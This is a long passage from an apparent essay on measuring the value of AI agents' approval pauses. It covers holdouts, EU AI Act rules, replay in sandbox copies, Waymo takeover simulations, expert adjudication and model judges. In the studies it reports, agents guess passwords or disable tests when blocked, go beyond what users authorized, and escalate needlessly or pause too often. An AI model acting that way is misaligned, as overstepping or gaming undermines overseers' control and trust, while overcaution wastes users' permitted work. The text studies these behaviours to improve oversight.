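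A company that plans a release holdout should therefore expect some objections, even if the holdout is harmless. Such objections don't show that the holdout is wrong, but hiding it would be a bad response, because people who discover a secret test have a better reason to complain. In Esade's interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn advises companies to test only policies that people would accept outside an experiment, and to survey users when in doubt. For an agent, the survey should ask whether people would accept a permanent rule that lets the agent take such actions without asking. Many might accept that rule for small refunds, but probably few would for unreviewed emails to strangers, and applying the rule at random wouldn't make it more acceptable.

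### European rules on oversight and real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight and real-world testing of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Agents that edit code or issue refunds are usually not classed as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. It doesn't generally require approval before each action, although two people usually have to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Once the article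 applies, a company that randomly switches off a high-risk system's approval step will need another effective way for people to oversee it.

Article 60 of the AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market or into service. It has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the company must get the national authority's approval for a test plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is approved automatically unless national law rules this out. The company must also register the test and finish it within six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

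Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, requires participants' free and informed consent before the test begins. The company must first tell them the test's nature and aims and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time. Article 60 exempts some law-enforcement tests that would be impossible if participants were asked for consent.

Few release holdouts will fall under these two articles, because companies usually run holdouts on agents that are already in use. The articles also offer limited protection to strangers, because the Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it, and someone who only receives an agent's email arguably does not. Other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, may still apply.

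### Conditions for a release

A company that meets the four premises still needs rules that limit the damage if it has misjudged them. The first caps the worst plausible loss from an action, rather than the average loss. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 million loss costs only $1 on average, less than the $3 for an action in the 0.6 percent band. But a small company could not cover a $1 million loss. With a cap of $500 per action, it would never release that action, while the $400 refund would qualify.

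The company should exclude some actions from the random sample however little harm it expects them to do, because its estimate may be wrong. These should include messages to outsiders, anything the agent would publish, deletions without a tested backup, changes to passwords or access rights, and decisions that affect someone's health, liberty or legal rights. The company has to exclude them before it draws the sample. The results won't apply to these actions, so the company can't use the results to justify letting them run without approval.

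The company also needs to write a stopping rule before the first release. For a group of actions whose risk it believes is below 1 percent, it could stop the holdout at the fourth harmful action within the first 100 releases. This rule would stop the holdout less than 2 percent of the time if the true risk were exactly 1 percent, and almost certainly if it were 14 percent, after about 29 releases on average. It would catch smaller errors less reliably. At a true risk of 3 percent, it would stop the holdout only about 35 percent of the time, so the company needs further limits for later stages. Damage in this stage could not exceed $2,000 as long as no single loss exceeded the $500 cap, and any loss above the cap should end the holdout at once.

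Someone has to look at the results as they arrive. Freedman rejected the idea that doctors can keep a clear conscience by agreeing not to see a trial's early results, and thought a trial should end once no open-minded expert who knew the results would still favor the losing treatment. Any stopping rule works less well when harm is discovered slowly. If harm takes two months to surface and the company releases 100 actions a month, it will have released 200 before it learns of the first harm. It should release a small batch and wait long enough for most harm to surface before releasing more.

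Anyone who suffers a loss from a released action, including third parties whom the exclusion list failed to protect, should receive full compensation without having to prove the company was careless. A promise to pay also encourages people to report damage, which makes the count of harmful actions more complete, although the company will have to check for false claims. Compensation doesn't make an irreversible harm acceptable, so it can't replace the cap or the list.

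Finally, the company should tell users in advance that it will skip some pauses at random, which kinds of action this affects and how to opt out. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which of two treatments is better and asking them to help find out, and a company could do the same with its users. It doesn't have to announce each release as it happens, because that might lead people to watch the action more closely than usual. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining an experiment afterwards when advance disclosure could distort it. The company should send each user a list of the released actions soon after they run, while there is still time to check for damage and undo it.

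## Running the paused action in a copy of its environment

A company shouldn't let a flagged action run for real if it can learn the same thing from a copy, and much of a coding agent's environment is easy to copy. Suppose the agent pauses before deleting some branches, and its software saves the repository, the conversation and the agent's settings at that point. An evaluator later loads this saved state onto two isolated machines. The deletion goes ahead on one, while on the other the agent pauses and a person, or a program standing in for one, responds. The same agent then continues in each copy until it finishes the task, and the evaluator calculates the loss in both. The difference is an estimate of Y(run) − Y(pause), the value of that pause.

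Nobody can observe the results of both running and not running the action in the real repository, so Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference remains. The evaluator gets around it by assuming that two copies of one saved state are interchangeable, which is much safer to assume of two identical disks than of two pupils or two defendants.

If the user refused the real deletion, the log already records what happened after the pause, so only the deletion has to be run in a copy. Running the pause in a second copy is still useful because flaws shared by both copies tend to cancel out when their outcomes are compared. Also, if the outcome of the pause in the copy is very different from what really happened, the copy is probably a poor one.

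### Four choices at 1,036 decision points

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, applied this method to ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes stored data with tools. They saved the state at 1,036 decision points and tried up to four choices at each, depending on which were available: asking the user, looking something up, making a change the agent could undo, and making one it couldn't. This took 3,115 runs. In each run, they restricted the agent to one kind of action for a single turn, then lifted the restriction and let the same model finish the task.

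They scored every run as

success − interaction cost − critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepted without the required authorization. A fully successful run with an interaction cost of 0.3 scores 0.7. A run that fails at the same cost after a critical error scores −1.3. A critical error therefore counts as much as failing the task, whereas harm in the worked example costs 100 times as much as a review. An evaluator with different costs can rescore the runs because the researchers stored the three results separately.

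Always asking the user scored 0.165 lower than the best rule that made the same choice every time, while always looking something up scored only 0.007 lower. "Asking" here includes any question to the user, so it is broader than escalation. Asking was the best choice at some points, but doing it every time was clearly too much.

The researchers trained a small model on these results to choose the agent's actions. It asked the user at only 0.36 percent of decision points, and about 45 percent of its shortfall from the best choices came from points where asking was best. In 24 pairs of tasks, they moved a missing fact between the stored data and the user's private knowledge, so that the agent should look it up in one task and ask in the other. The model ranked looking it up above asking in both tasks of every pair. Running every choice had revealed points where the agent should have asked,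 which an ordinary log would not have shown, but training on the results did not fix those omissions.

When the small model chose the actions throughout a task, the benchmark's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.071. The researchers therefore returned control to the agent once the model had picked the same kind of action three times in a row. With that rule, the average score on 89 new families of tasks rose by 0.058 for an agent with 4 billion parameters, 0.022 for one with 8 billion and 0.025 for one with 14 billion.

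A family consists of variants of one task, which tend to succeed or fail together. When Liu and colleagues allowed for this, the 95 percent interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.130 for the smallest agent and from −0.021 to 0.066 for the middle one. Both intervals include zero. Critical errors also became more common in every evaluation where the researchers reported them, so a company for which such errors are expensive could lose money by using an agent with a higher score.

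### Why one run per choice can mislead

The researchers ran each choice only once. When they repeated the process three times with different random seeds, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though they had set the model to minimize randomness.

Suppose an action does no damage itself but leads the agent into a $500 mistake later in 3 percent of runs. A pause costs $5 and prevents the mistake, so it saves $10 on average. If the evaluator runs each choice once, 97 percent of the time they will see no mistake and wrongly conclude that the pause wasted $5. Even if they run the action 100 times, there is about a 5 percent chance that the mistake never appears. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which one choice is 0.9 points better than another 11 percent of the time and 0.1 points worse the rest of the time. It is slightly better on average but loses 89 percent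 of single comparisons.

Repeated runs help only when chance affects the outcome, for example through the agent's later decisions or a simulated user's replies. They don't help when the action deletes a branch that holds the only copy of someone's work, because every run destroys that work.

Estimating an average also takes fewer repeat runs of each action than judging an individual pause. If an evaluator runs 300 different actions once each, and each has a 3 percent chance of doing harm, about nine will do harm. That gives the right average rate even though most of the individual comparisons are wrong. In Liu and colleagues' three rounds, the best single-choice rule stayed the same, and the trained model's average advantage over it was similar each time.

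Stopping the runs early can cause a worse error that repeating them won't fix. Liu and colleagues tried their method on a second benchmark, τ²-bench, and cut off each run after a fixed number of turns to save money. The benchmark gives zero to any conversation that doesn't end by itself. Handing over to a person ends the conversation, so only that choice could score above zero. A model trained on these scores handed over at all 6,771 decision points. The researchers recognized the fault and drew no conclusion about the agents, but an evaluator who overlooked it would have concluded that the agent should always hand over.

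### Faults that the experimenters planted

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, whether a question was needless depended on how the rest of the run went. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, designed their tests so that they knew in advance whether a question would be needless, as an evaluator does with planted commands. They took 102 software bugs that an agent could fix, interfered with the agent's work in one of twelve ways, and ran eight models with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. They did 19,371 runs in total, including runs without any interference.

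Some faults, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change, needed outside help. Without the handoff tool, agents had usually seen enough to recognize such a fault after seven or eight steps, but 34.0 percent of these runs still used up their budget of 80 steps, compared with 6.7 percent of runs with the tool. After recognizable evidence of the fault had appeared, agents tried something unsafe, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, in 3.9 percent of runs without the tool and 0.7 percent with it.

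Two faults were temporary. One made a single Git command fail, and the other made the agent's sandbox reject two commands before recovering. An agent that handed the task over instead of trying again had escalated needlessly. Agents did this in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, and left the bug unfixed in all ten.

Terra repaired temporary faults in 143 of 204 runs (70.1 percent) without the handoff tool and in 130 of 204 (63.7 percent) with it. Its nine needless handoffs can account for at most nine of the 13 lost repairs. The researchers don't mark the drop as statistically significant, so some of it may be due to chance.

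These results show how models respond to each kind of fault, but the researchers chose how often each kind occurred. Terra handed over needlessly in 9 of 102 runs in which the sandbox failed temporarily. At that rate, a company whose sandbox fails temporarily 900 times a month would get about 80 needless handoffs, however much time the tool saved on lasting faults.

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens after the agent gets a response. On a different set of bugs, a script repaired the environment when the agent escalated, and the agent carried on. Reminding a Qwen model of the errors it had already seen raised its escalation rate in blocked runs from 16.3 to 42.5 percent, and the share of bugs it fixed from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. A real engineer might take an hour to reply or fix the wrong thing, so escalating would probably help less in practice.

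### Takeovers in Waymo's test cars

When a safety driver takes over a self-driving car, nobody sees what the car would have done by itself. Developers of these cars faced this problem years before it came up with coding agents. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened without the takeovers for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, which drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel.

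For each takeover, the researchers started the same version of the driving software from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor readings, and calculated where the car would have gone. They first assumed that other road users would have moved as recorded. If the car's new path crossed another road user's recorded path, they replaced that person's movements with a model of how people brake or swerve.

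In one example, a self-driving car slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross. The operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If a simulation leaves out the takeover but replays that driver's recorded movements, she hits the slowing car, although in reality she would probably have braked.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how large this error can be by testing four driving systems in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. When the other vehicles only repeated their recorded movements, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that was not the tested system's fault, compared with 9 when those vehicles could react. Collisions that were the system's fault did not change significantly (113 and 139). They did not test whether their simulated drivers react as real ones do.

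Waymo's cars touched another road user 20 times in the period studied, which also included 65,000 miles without an operator. The simulations added 27 contacts that takeovers seem to have prevented, for a total of 47. Schwall and colleagues count 18 real and 29 simulated contacts, because they treat two of the real ones, which would have been worse without the takeover, as simulated. Five of the simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag, and none would have been expected to cause life-threatening injuries.

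More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, but not all of those were excessive. The figure covers every time automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of those takeovers had to do with safety. Some of the operators' safety takeovers may also have been justified by the risk at the time, even though the simulated car made no contact.

Each simulation gave the other person only one possible reaction. In one, a driver on the wrong side of the road hits the stopped Waymo car at 29 miles per hour. The researchers assumed that this driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. If she had looked up in time, there would have been no crash. The method can also miss crashes. They modeled people's reactions only if the paths crossed in the first simulation, so this step could remove a collision but never add one with a distracted driver. Schwall and colleagues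 accept that such simulations predict possible outcomes and can't settle what would actually have happened.

Waymo (2026) has since announced a simulator that generates camera images and laser measurements for routes the car never drove. Waymo intends to use it partly to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have driven "more confidently", which would directly test for excess caution. In the announcement, Waymo doesn't say how often the simulator's predictions are right. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman cautions that even the best simulators can't predict every random hazard.

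### Effects that leave the copy

Waymo had to predict other people's behavior for only a few seconds, but the harm from an agent's action may not appear for a month. A copied repository can show that a deleted branch held the server's only version of some work, but not whether a colleague had another version on her laptop or still needed the work.

Messages and payments are harder still, because the evaluator has to block or fake them. If the copy blocks an email, the agent may get an error it would not otherwise have seen and look for a workaround. If a program simulates sending the email, someone has to invent the reply, just as someone has to invent the customer for a simulated refund.

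*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a snapshot before approving it. The system switches off outside connections because a rollback can't undo anything sent from the machine. A company that kept the results would have a record of what blocked commands did to the copy of its files, but not of what they would have done to anyone else.

Simulated users can also make pausing look better than it is, because a program can answer every question promptly and correctly. In version A of the worked example, a simulated reviewer that refused every harmful action would make money-losing pauses seem profitable. The evaluator should use the copy to estimate what the action would have done, but take the catch rate from tests of real reviewers.

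Some environments are too large to copy at every pause. A company could copy part of a customer database, but that part may not include the few records the action would have damaged. It could replace real names and addresses with invented ones to protect customers, but a command that merges duplicate accounts might then merge different accounts than it would have in the real database. A copy made a week after the pause will also contain a week of other people's changes, and it may lack whatever the agent had in memory.

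### Bias, privacy and cost

An evaluator can test how accurate the copies are by rerunning actions whose real outcomes are on record. Suppose the company in version B saved the state before every action. It reruns the 45 harmful actions that ran without a pause, and the copies reproduce 36 of the harms, or 80 percent. It also reruns a sample of harmless actions, and none of them does harm in the copies. The company then runs the 1,000 paused actions in copies and finds 32 that do harm. Dividing 32 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 40, which is the true number. Because the test used only 45 known harms, the copies' detection rate could be from about 65 to 90 percent, which puts the estimate between about 35 and 49.

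This correction assumes that copies miss the same share of harm among paused actions as among actions that ran. They may well miss more, because a cautious agent is especially likely to pause before actions whose effects a copy can't reproduce, such as emailing a stranger or paying a bill. The estimate would then be too low, and the agent would seem to pause too often. The evaluator can reduce this bias by checking each type of action separately and leaving out types for which the copy is no use. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar precaution. Waymo doesn't think simulation alone can show that a car is ready for the road, so it also runs tests on a closed course to check the assumptions behind its simulations.

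A sealed copy lets an evaluator study behavior that would be unacceptable in a live system. The agents that guessed passwords in Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, did so in sandboxes. But an agent can do real damage if its copy has a working network connection or a live payment key, and Anthropic has reported unintended actions on real websites during tests. The company should replace every working key with a fake one and block outside connections before the agent starts.

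Copies also create a privacy risk for people who gain nothing from the evaluation, because each copy gives somebody another place to steal their messages or medical details from. A company that would not let its evaluators read those messages in the live system has no better reason to let them read a copy. It should limit who can open the copies and delete each copy after scoring the results.

The computing cost depends on how long the agent takes to finish each task. If one run costs $0.50 and the evaluator runs each action ten times, testing all 1,000 paused actions would cost $5,000, as much as having a person review them. Testing a random sample of 200 would cost $1,000, while releasing 200 for real would cause an expected $4,000 of damage. The company must also pay engineers to build the copies and keep them up to date. Copying the environment of a coding agent that works in one repository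 may take little more than saving a disk image, but an agent that uses a dozen outside services needs a convincing imitation of each one.

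## Expert adjudication of paused actions

In expert adjudication, people who know a project review the agent's paused actions and judge what would have happened if each had gone ahead, or whether the agent should have paused. They may know things that a copy of the project can't show, such as whether a colleague still needed a branch. They can also judge actions that are too risky to release and that no copy can reproduce. Their judgments are still opinions, though, and the evaluator usually has no outcome to check them against.

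### Harm and permission

Adjudicators often get a single question, whether the agent was right to pause, that combines two. They have to predict whether the action would have caused harm, and judge whether the agent should have paused, given what it had permission to do and the risk and drawbacks at that moment.

Whether an action did harm doesn't settle whether the agent should have paused. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user says "cancel my job," and the agent searches a shared cluster of computers, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Even if the job was the user's and deleting it would have harmed nobody, the agent should have paused, because it was guessing and the job could have been a colleague's. Now suppose a user asks the agent to delete a branch, adds that it holds the only copy of some old work, and regrets the deletion a month later.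 The deletion did harm, but the agent had no reason to ask for approval, because the user had requested it knowing what would be lost.

Tests of automatic checks increasingly treat permission separately from harm. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) keeps the operation identical and changes only whether the agent is allowed to do it. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), each task comes with a list of the things the agent may modify, and an action counts as authorized only if everything it explicitly targets is on the list. Two people can apply that rule and get the same answer, but the rule doesn't test for harm, so an agent that damages a listed file by filling it with nonsense still counts as authorized.

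To use the break-even formula, an evaluator needs the experts' judgments of whether the actions would have caused harm. Experts may think that a 3 percent risk of harm justifies a pause, so three experts could say that the agent should have paused before 60 percent of its actions without believing that 60 percent would have caused harm.

### Patients whose treatment was withdrawn

The best-documented example of experts adjudicating hidden outcomes comes from medicine. Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If the doctors see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up.

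In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 international experts reviewed the cases of cardiac arrest patients at one US hospital. Groups of three or four experts met by video to go through a patient's anonymized records and brain scans and ask questions. Each expert then separately estimated how likely the patient would have been to regain consciousness and leave the hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven options: no chance, up to 1 percent, 1 to 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 25, 25 to 50, and over 50 percent.

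*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* used these estimates to study prediction models. Of its 2,497 patients, 1,429 had hidden outcomes, 867 because doctors withdrew life support and 562 because organ failure or another cardiac arrest cut treatment short. Each of the 1,429 had three to five estimates.

The experts often disagreed about whether a patient had any real chance, which Elmer and colleagues defined as at least 1 percent. By their count, every expert put the chance below 1 percent for 518 of the 1,431 patients and at 1 percent or more for 227. The experts split over the other 686, nearly half. For 271 patients, the highest and lowest answers were at least three steps apart, such as no chance and 5 to 10 percent. The typical expert still reported being "very certain." The break-even risk with a perfect reviewer in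 the worked example is also 1 percent. So if a panel split like this over an agent's actions, the evaluator would have no clear answer for about half of them.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* treats the estimates as a record of what experts believe, not as the truth. No one can look up whether a patient who died would have recovered, and experts may disagree because the case really was uncertain. When people label a photograph, by contrast, their disagreements are usually errors about an answer that somebody could look up. Elmer and colleagues showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, and the typical answer did not change. This suggests the experts were consistent, but they could have been wrong both times.

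One worry is that expert judgment can rest on a self-fulfilling prophecy. A doctor who has learned that patients with a certain brain-scan result die sees that result in a new patient and advises the family to withdraw life support. The patient dies, which seems to confirm what she had learned, although the patient might have woken up with another week of treatment. The experts on the panel had learned in the same way, without ever finding out how patients taken off life support would have fared if treatment had continued.

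An agent's log can mislead people in the same way. Suppose reviewers refuse every command that touches a company's main database. A new reviewer sees many refusals in the log and concludes that such commands are dangerous, even though none of them ever ran. A developer then trains the next version of the agent to treat past refusals as harms, and it pauses even more.

### Models that look alike until they reach the hidden cases

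Evaluators may hope to avoid using experts by training models on the known outcomes and choosing the one that predicts best. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) tests ten ways of handling the hidden outcomes, some of which use the panel's answers. The table shows five of them. The accuracy score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above a randomly chosen patient who did not.

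| How the model treated hidden outcomes | Accuracy score on known outcomes | Hidden cases given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used every expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used the most optimistic estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

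The scores are too close to help anyone choose between the models. But doctors often use the 1 percent line when deciding whether to continue treatment, and the models differ widely on which patients fall below it. For 19.6 percent of the patients with hidden outcomes, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of 1 percent or less while another predicted more than 10 percent. Seventy-four patients were also in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's, so shifting all of a model's predictions up or down would not remove the disagreement.

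*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* found the same pattern with two neural networks that scored nearly the same on known outcomes (0.882 and 0.884). The first learned only from known outcomes, and its predictions for the hidden cases differed from the experts' average estimates by 41 percentage points. The second also learned to match the experts, and its predictions differed by only 5 points.

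The second network looks much better, but partly because it gave nearly everybody a low chance of recovery. On patients with known outcomes, its average squared error was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first network. Since 68 percent of those patients recovered, giving each of them a 68 percent chance would have produced an error of about 0.218. The second network also lowered its predictions for patients whom every expert had given more than a 1 percent chance. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor target on its own.

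Two models of an agent's risks could do equally well on the 9,000 actions that ran but disagree about the 1,000 it paused. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend scoring models on the known cases and separately comparing their predictions for the hidden cases. For an agent, that comparison would also show adjudicators which paused actions to focus on, because their answers matter most where otherwise equal models disagree.

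### Anthropic's 52 overeager actions

In its March 2026 report on auto mode, Anthropic tested the automatic check on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized. The check blocked about 40 of the ordinary calls (0.4 percent) and missed about nine of the overeager actions (17 percent).

With 52 actions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 8 to 30 percent. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 220 actions. Examples are scarce because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice it.

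Anthropic found the 52 overeager actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for the check to detect. If employees noticed only half of all overeager actions and the check missed 40 percent of the other half, its true miss rate would be about 28 percent. An independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did.

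The 52 labels record judgments about permission, not harm, so the miss rate can't be used to work out how much damage the check prevents.

The two sets also can't be combined to find the best threshold. The check starts with a quick filter, which on its own would block 8.5 percent of ordinary calls and miss 6.6 percent of overeager ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the filter flags, which reduces wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. The second stage therefore allows about 810 more of every 10,000 ordinary calls. To decide whether that is worth the extra misses, an evaluator would need to know how many overeager actions occur per 10,000 calls, but the 52 overeager actions came from an unknown number of calls.

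If overeager calls are rare, most blocks will be mistakes. At a rate of one overeager call in 1,000, the check would block about 48 of every 10,000 calls, 40 of them mistakenly. Adjudicators could review all 48 in a day or two and estimate the proportion of mistaken blocks directly.

### What adjudicators should know

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. In the cardiac study, the experts knew the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. An adjudicator who knows that a deletion destroyed a week of work will probably say the agent should obviously have paused, even if the risk at the time was 0.25 percent.

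A paused action has no outcome to bias adjudicators, but knowing that the agent stopped and the user refused can have a similar effect, because adjudicators may assume that both had good reasons. Loyalty can also bias them. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did, in line with their colleagues' decisions, though Elmer and colleagues point out that the outsiders may have been less sure how the hospital worked.

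The best protection against bias is to hide information that could sway adjudicators, and what to hide depends on the question. The evaluator can first ask whether the agent should have paused, and at this stage adjudicators should see only what the agent could have known at the time. They should then see everything that came to light later, such as a second copy of the branch on a colleague's laptop, before judging whether the action would have done harm. In both rounds, the files should leave out whether the agent paused and what the reviewer decided, and the evaluator should mix in actions that ran without a pause so that adjudicators can't guess which ones were paused.

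The agent's own explanations are another source of bias. Anthropic removes them from a session before running its automatic check, because an agent could argue that its action is safe. The check did worse on the 52 overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and tool results. But without the tool results, the check can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Human adjudicators could see the tool results without the agent's commentary.

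### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Adjudicators should also give probabilities. Suppose an expert knows the exact risk of every paused action in the worked example and must say, yes or no, whether each would have done harm. She will say no to all 1,000, because even the riskiest have only a 14 percent chance. Each no is the best answer she can give, but together they imply zero harmful actions when the true number is 40. Her probabilities would have added up to 40.

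A scale with steps is easier to use than exact percentages, but the evaluator has to choose a number for each step. The table applies the cardiac study's scale to the 1,000 paused actions, assuming the expert always picks the right step.

| Paused actions | Step chosen | Harmful, using the bottom of the step | Using the middle | Using the top | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at 0.6% | Up to 1% | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
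| 300 at 3% | 1 to 5% | 3 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 200 at 14% | 10 to 25% | 20 | 35 | 50 | 28 |
| Total | | 23 | 46.5 | 70 | 40 |

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy*, the choice of number hardly affected how the models compared. But it can change an estimate of how many harms an agent's pauses prevented by a factor of three, so the agent's evaluator needs narrower steps, with a boundary at the break-even risk.

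The experts' answers also have to be combined, and an average can mislead when the experts know different things. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a deletion at 60 percent because she knows that a colleague still uses the branch, and two others who don't know this say 1 percent. The average is about 21 percent, which is far from all three estimates. The cardiac panel reduced this problem by letting the experts hear one another's questions before they answered separately, so they shared facts without revealing their conclusions.

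If experts still disagree, the evaluator can use the most relaxed and most worried experts' totals as bounds and check whether the pauses are worthwhile at both.

### Scoring the experts

An evaluator can test experts on actions whose outcomes are on record. In a well-known method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts answer the questions of interest along with others whose answers the analyst already knows. The analyst scores each expert on calibration (whether things they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time) and informativeness (how definite their answers are). The product of the two scores determines how much weight the expert's answers to the questions of interest get, and an expert with very poor calibration gets none. Both scores are necessary because calibration alone doesn't show that an expert can distinguish risky actions from safe ones. If 0.5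 percent of the actions that were allowed to run caused harm, an expert who put the risk of every one at 0.5 percent would be perfectly calibrated without making that distinction.

Elmer and colleagues included a simpler test by mixing in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. No expert rated any of these patients below the 25 to 50 percent range. The experts could therefore recognize patients who would recover, although the files ran up to discharge and so probably showed the patients improving. The test does not establish whether a patient rated at 1 percent had a 1 percent chance of recovery, because an expert who gave every patient a better than even chance would also have passed.

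The test cases for an agent should include both harmful and harmless actions, in their natural proportions if the evaluator wants to check calibration. Suppose an expert rates 200 random actions that ran and puts their average risk at 0.75 percent. According to the log, 0.5 percent of such actions did harm, so the expert's average estimate is 1.5 times the actual rate. If the same expert puts the average risk of the paused actions at 6 percent, dividing by 1.5 gives 4 percent, which is correct if the expert exaggerates equally for both kinds of action. Only the outcomes of some paused actions, such as ones released at random, could confirm that assumption.

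Checking the accuracy of one expert's low risk estimates takes many cases. Suppose she estimates that each of 100 actions has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, when the true chance is 3 percent. There is a 42 percent chance that two or fewer of them will cause harm, a result that would also be unsurprising if her estimates were right.

### When all the experts agree

Reviewers always refuse some plainly dangerous actions, so the log has no outcomes for them and reweighting it cannot supply any. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using experts' agreement to fill in such missing outcomes. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. Where the model gives less than a 5 percent chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome, they treat the experts' judgment as the outcome. Elsewhere,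 they use the recorded outcomes.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extended this to records in which only one expert saw each case. The method also checks that apparent agreement does not come from one or two people who handled all the cases of a certain kind. It was tested on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. A model trained only on who was later admitted to the hospital scored 0.796 for identifying these patients, on the same kind of scale as the cardiac models. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised the score to about 0.86. The gain held even when the experts wrongly turned away 72 percent of one group, because their decisions about that group were too inconsistent for the method to copy.

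The method failed when all 20 experts shared a prejudice. The score was 0.816 when half of them turned away every woman, but it fell to 0.602 when all of them did, well below the 0.795 that the model reached without any expert decisions. The records can't show whether experts agree because they know something or because they share a mistake. The researchers suggest checking whether the method greatly changes how often different groups are selected. A large change is a warning sign but not proof of a shared prejudice, because the groups' needs may differ.

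When adjudicators unanimously refuse to let an agent publish a customer database, their agreement probably reflects knowledge. Unanimous approval is weaker evidence of knowledge, because most testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study approved a plainly dangerous command. Adjudicators from different jobs, such as security staff and the people who own the data, are less likely to share a blind spot than three engineers from the team that built the agent.

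Experts can also notice harm that the log does not record. At the child-protection hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, the recorded outcome was whether the authorities later removed a child from home. A model trained on this outcome missed some cases that staff treated as high-risk, since a child can be in danger without needing to leave home. Similarly, an agent's log may record a crashed server but not a breach of someone's privacy.

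### Model judges

Language models can adjudicate thousands of paused actions cheaply, but their mistakes may coincide with the agent's. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. If the agent and the judge both treat a vague request as permission, they will agree, and the evaluator will miss the error. Asking the same model ten times does not help, because its answers will share the misunderstanding.

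*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* attributes such errors not only to poor judgment but also to missing information about what an action would affect and unclear rules about what the user has authorized. An evaluator can fix both of these problems by giving the judge a written list of what the task is allowed to touch, which would also help human adjudicators.

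Model judges, like human ones, need to be tested on known cases. The test should include actions that the agent wrongly believed it had permission to take, because a judge that catches only obvious dangers could pass a test without them. The evaluator can then have people adjudicate a random sample of the judge's answers, including those where it reported no problem.

### Privacy, discretion and cost

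Adjudication exposes nobody to new harm from the agent, but the adjudicators have to read what people wrote. An ethics board let Elmer and colleagues proceed without consent because the risk was minimal, and the researchers removed patients' identities from the files. An agent's records are harder to anonymize, because an adjudicator who can't see who owned a branch may be unable to tell whether the owner still needed it. In some cases the evaluator can ask the owner directly, which also gives a say to the person who would have borne the loss.

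A company has a lot of discretion because there are many defensible ways to handle the answers. If it wants fewer pauses, it could try ten methods and publish the one that gives the lowest estimate of risk. It should therefore choose the method before it sees the answers. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend reporting how and why the labels were made, which assumptions they rest on, which choices were arbitrary, and the results of every method considered.

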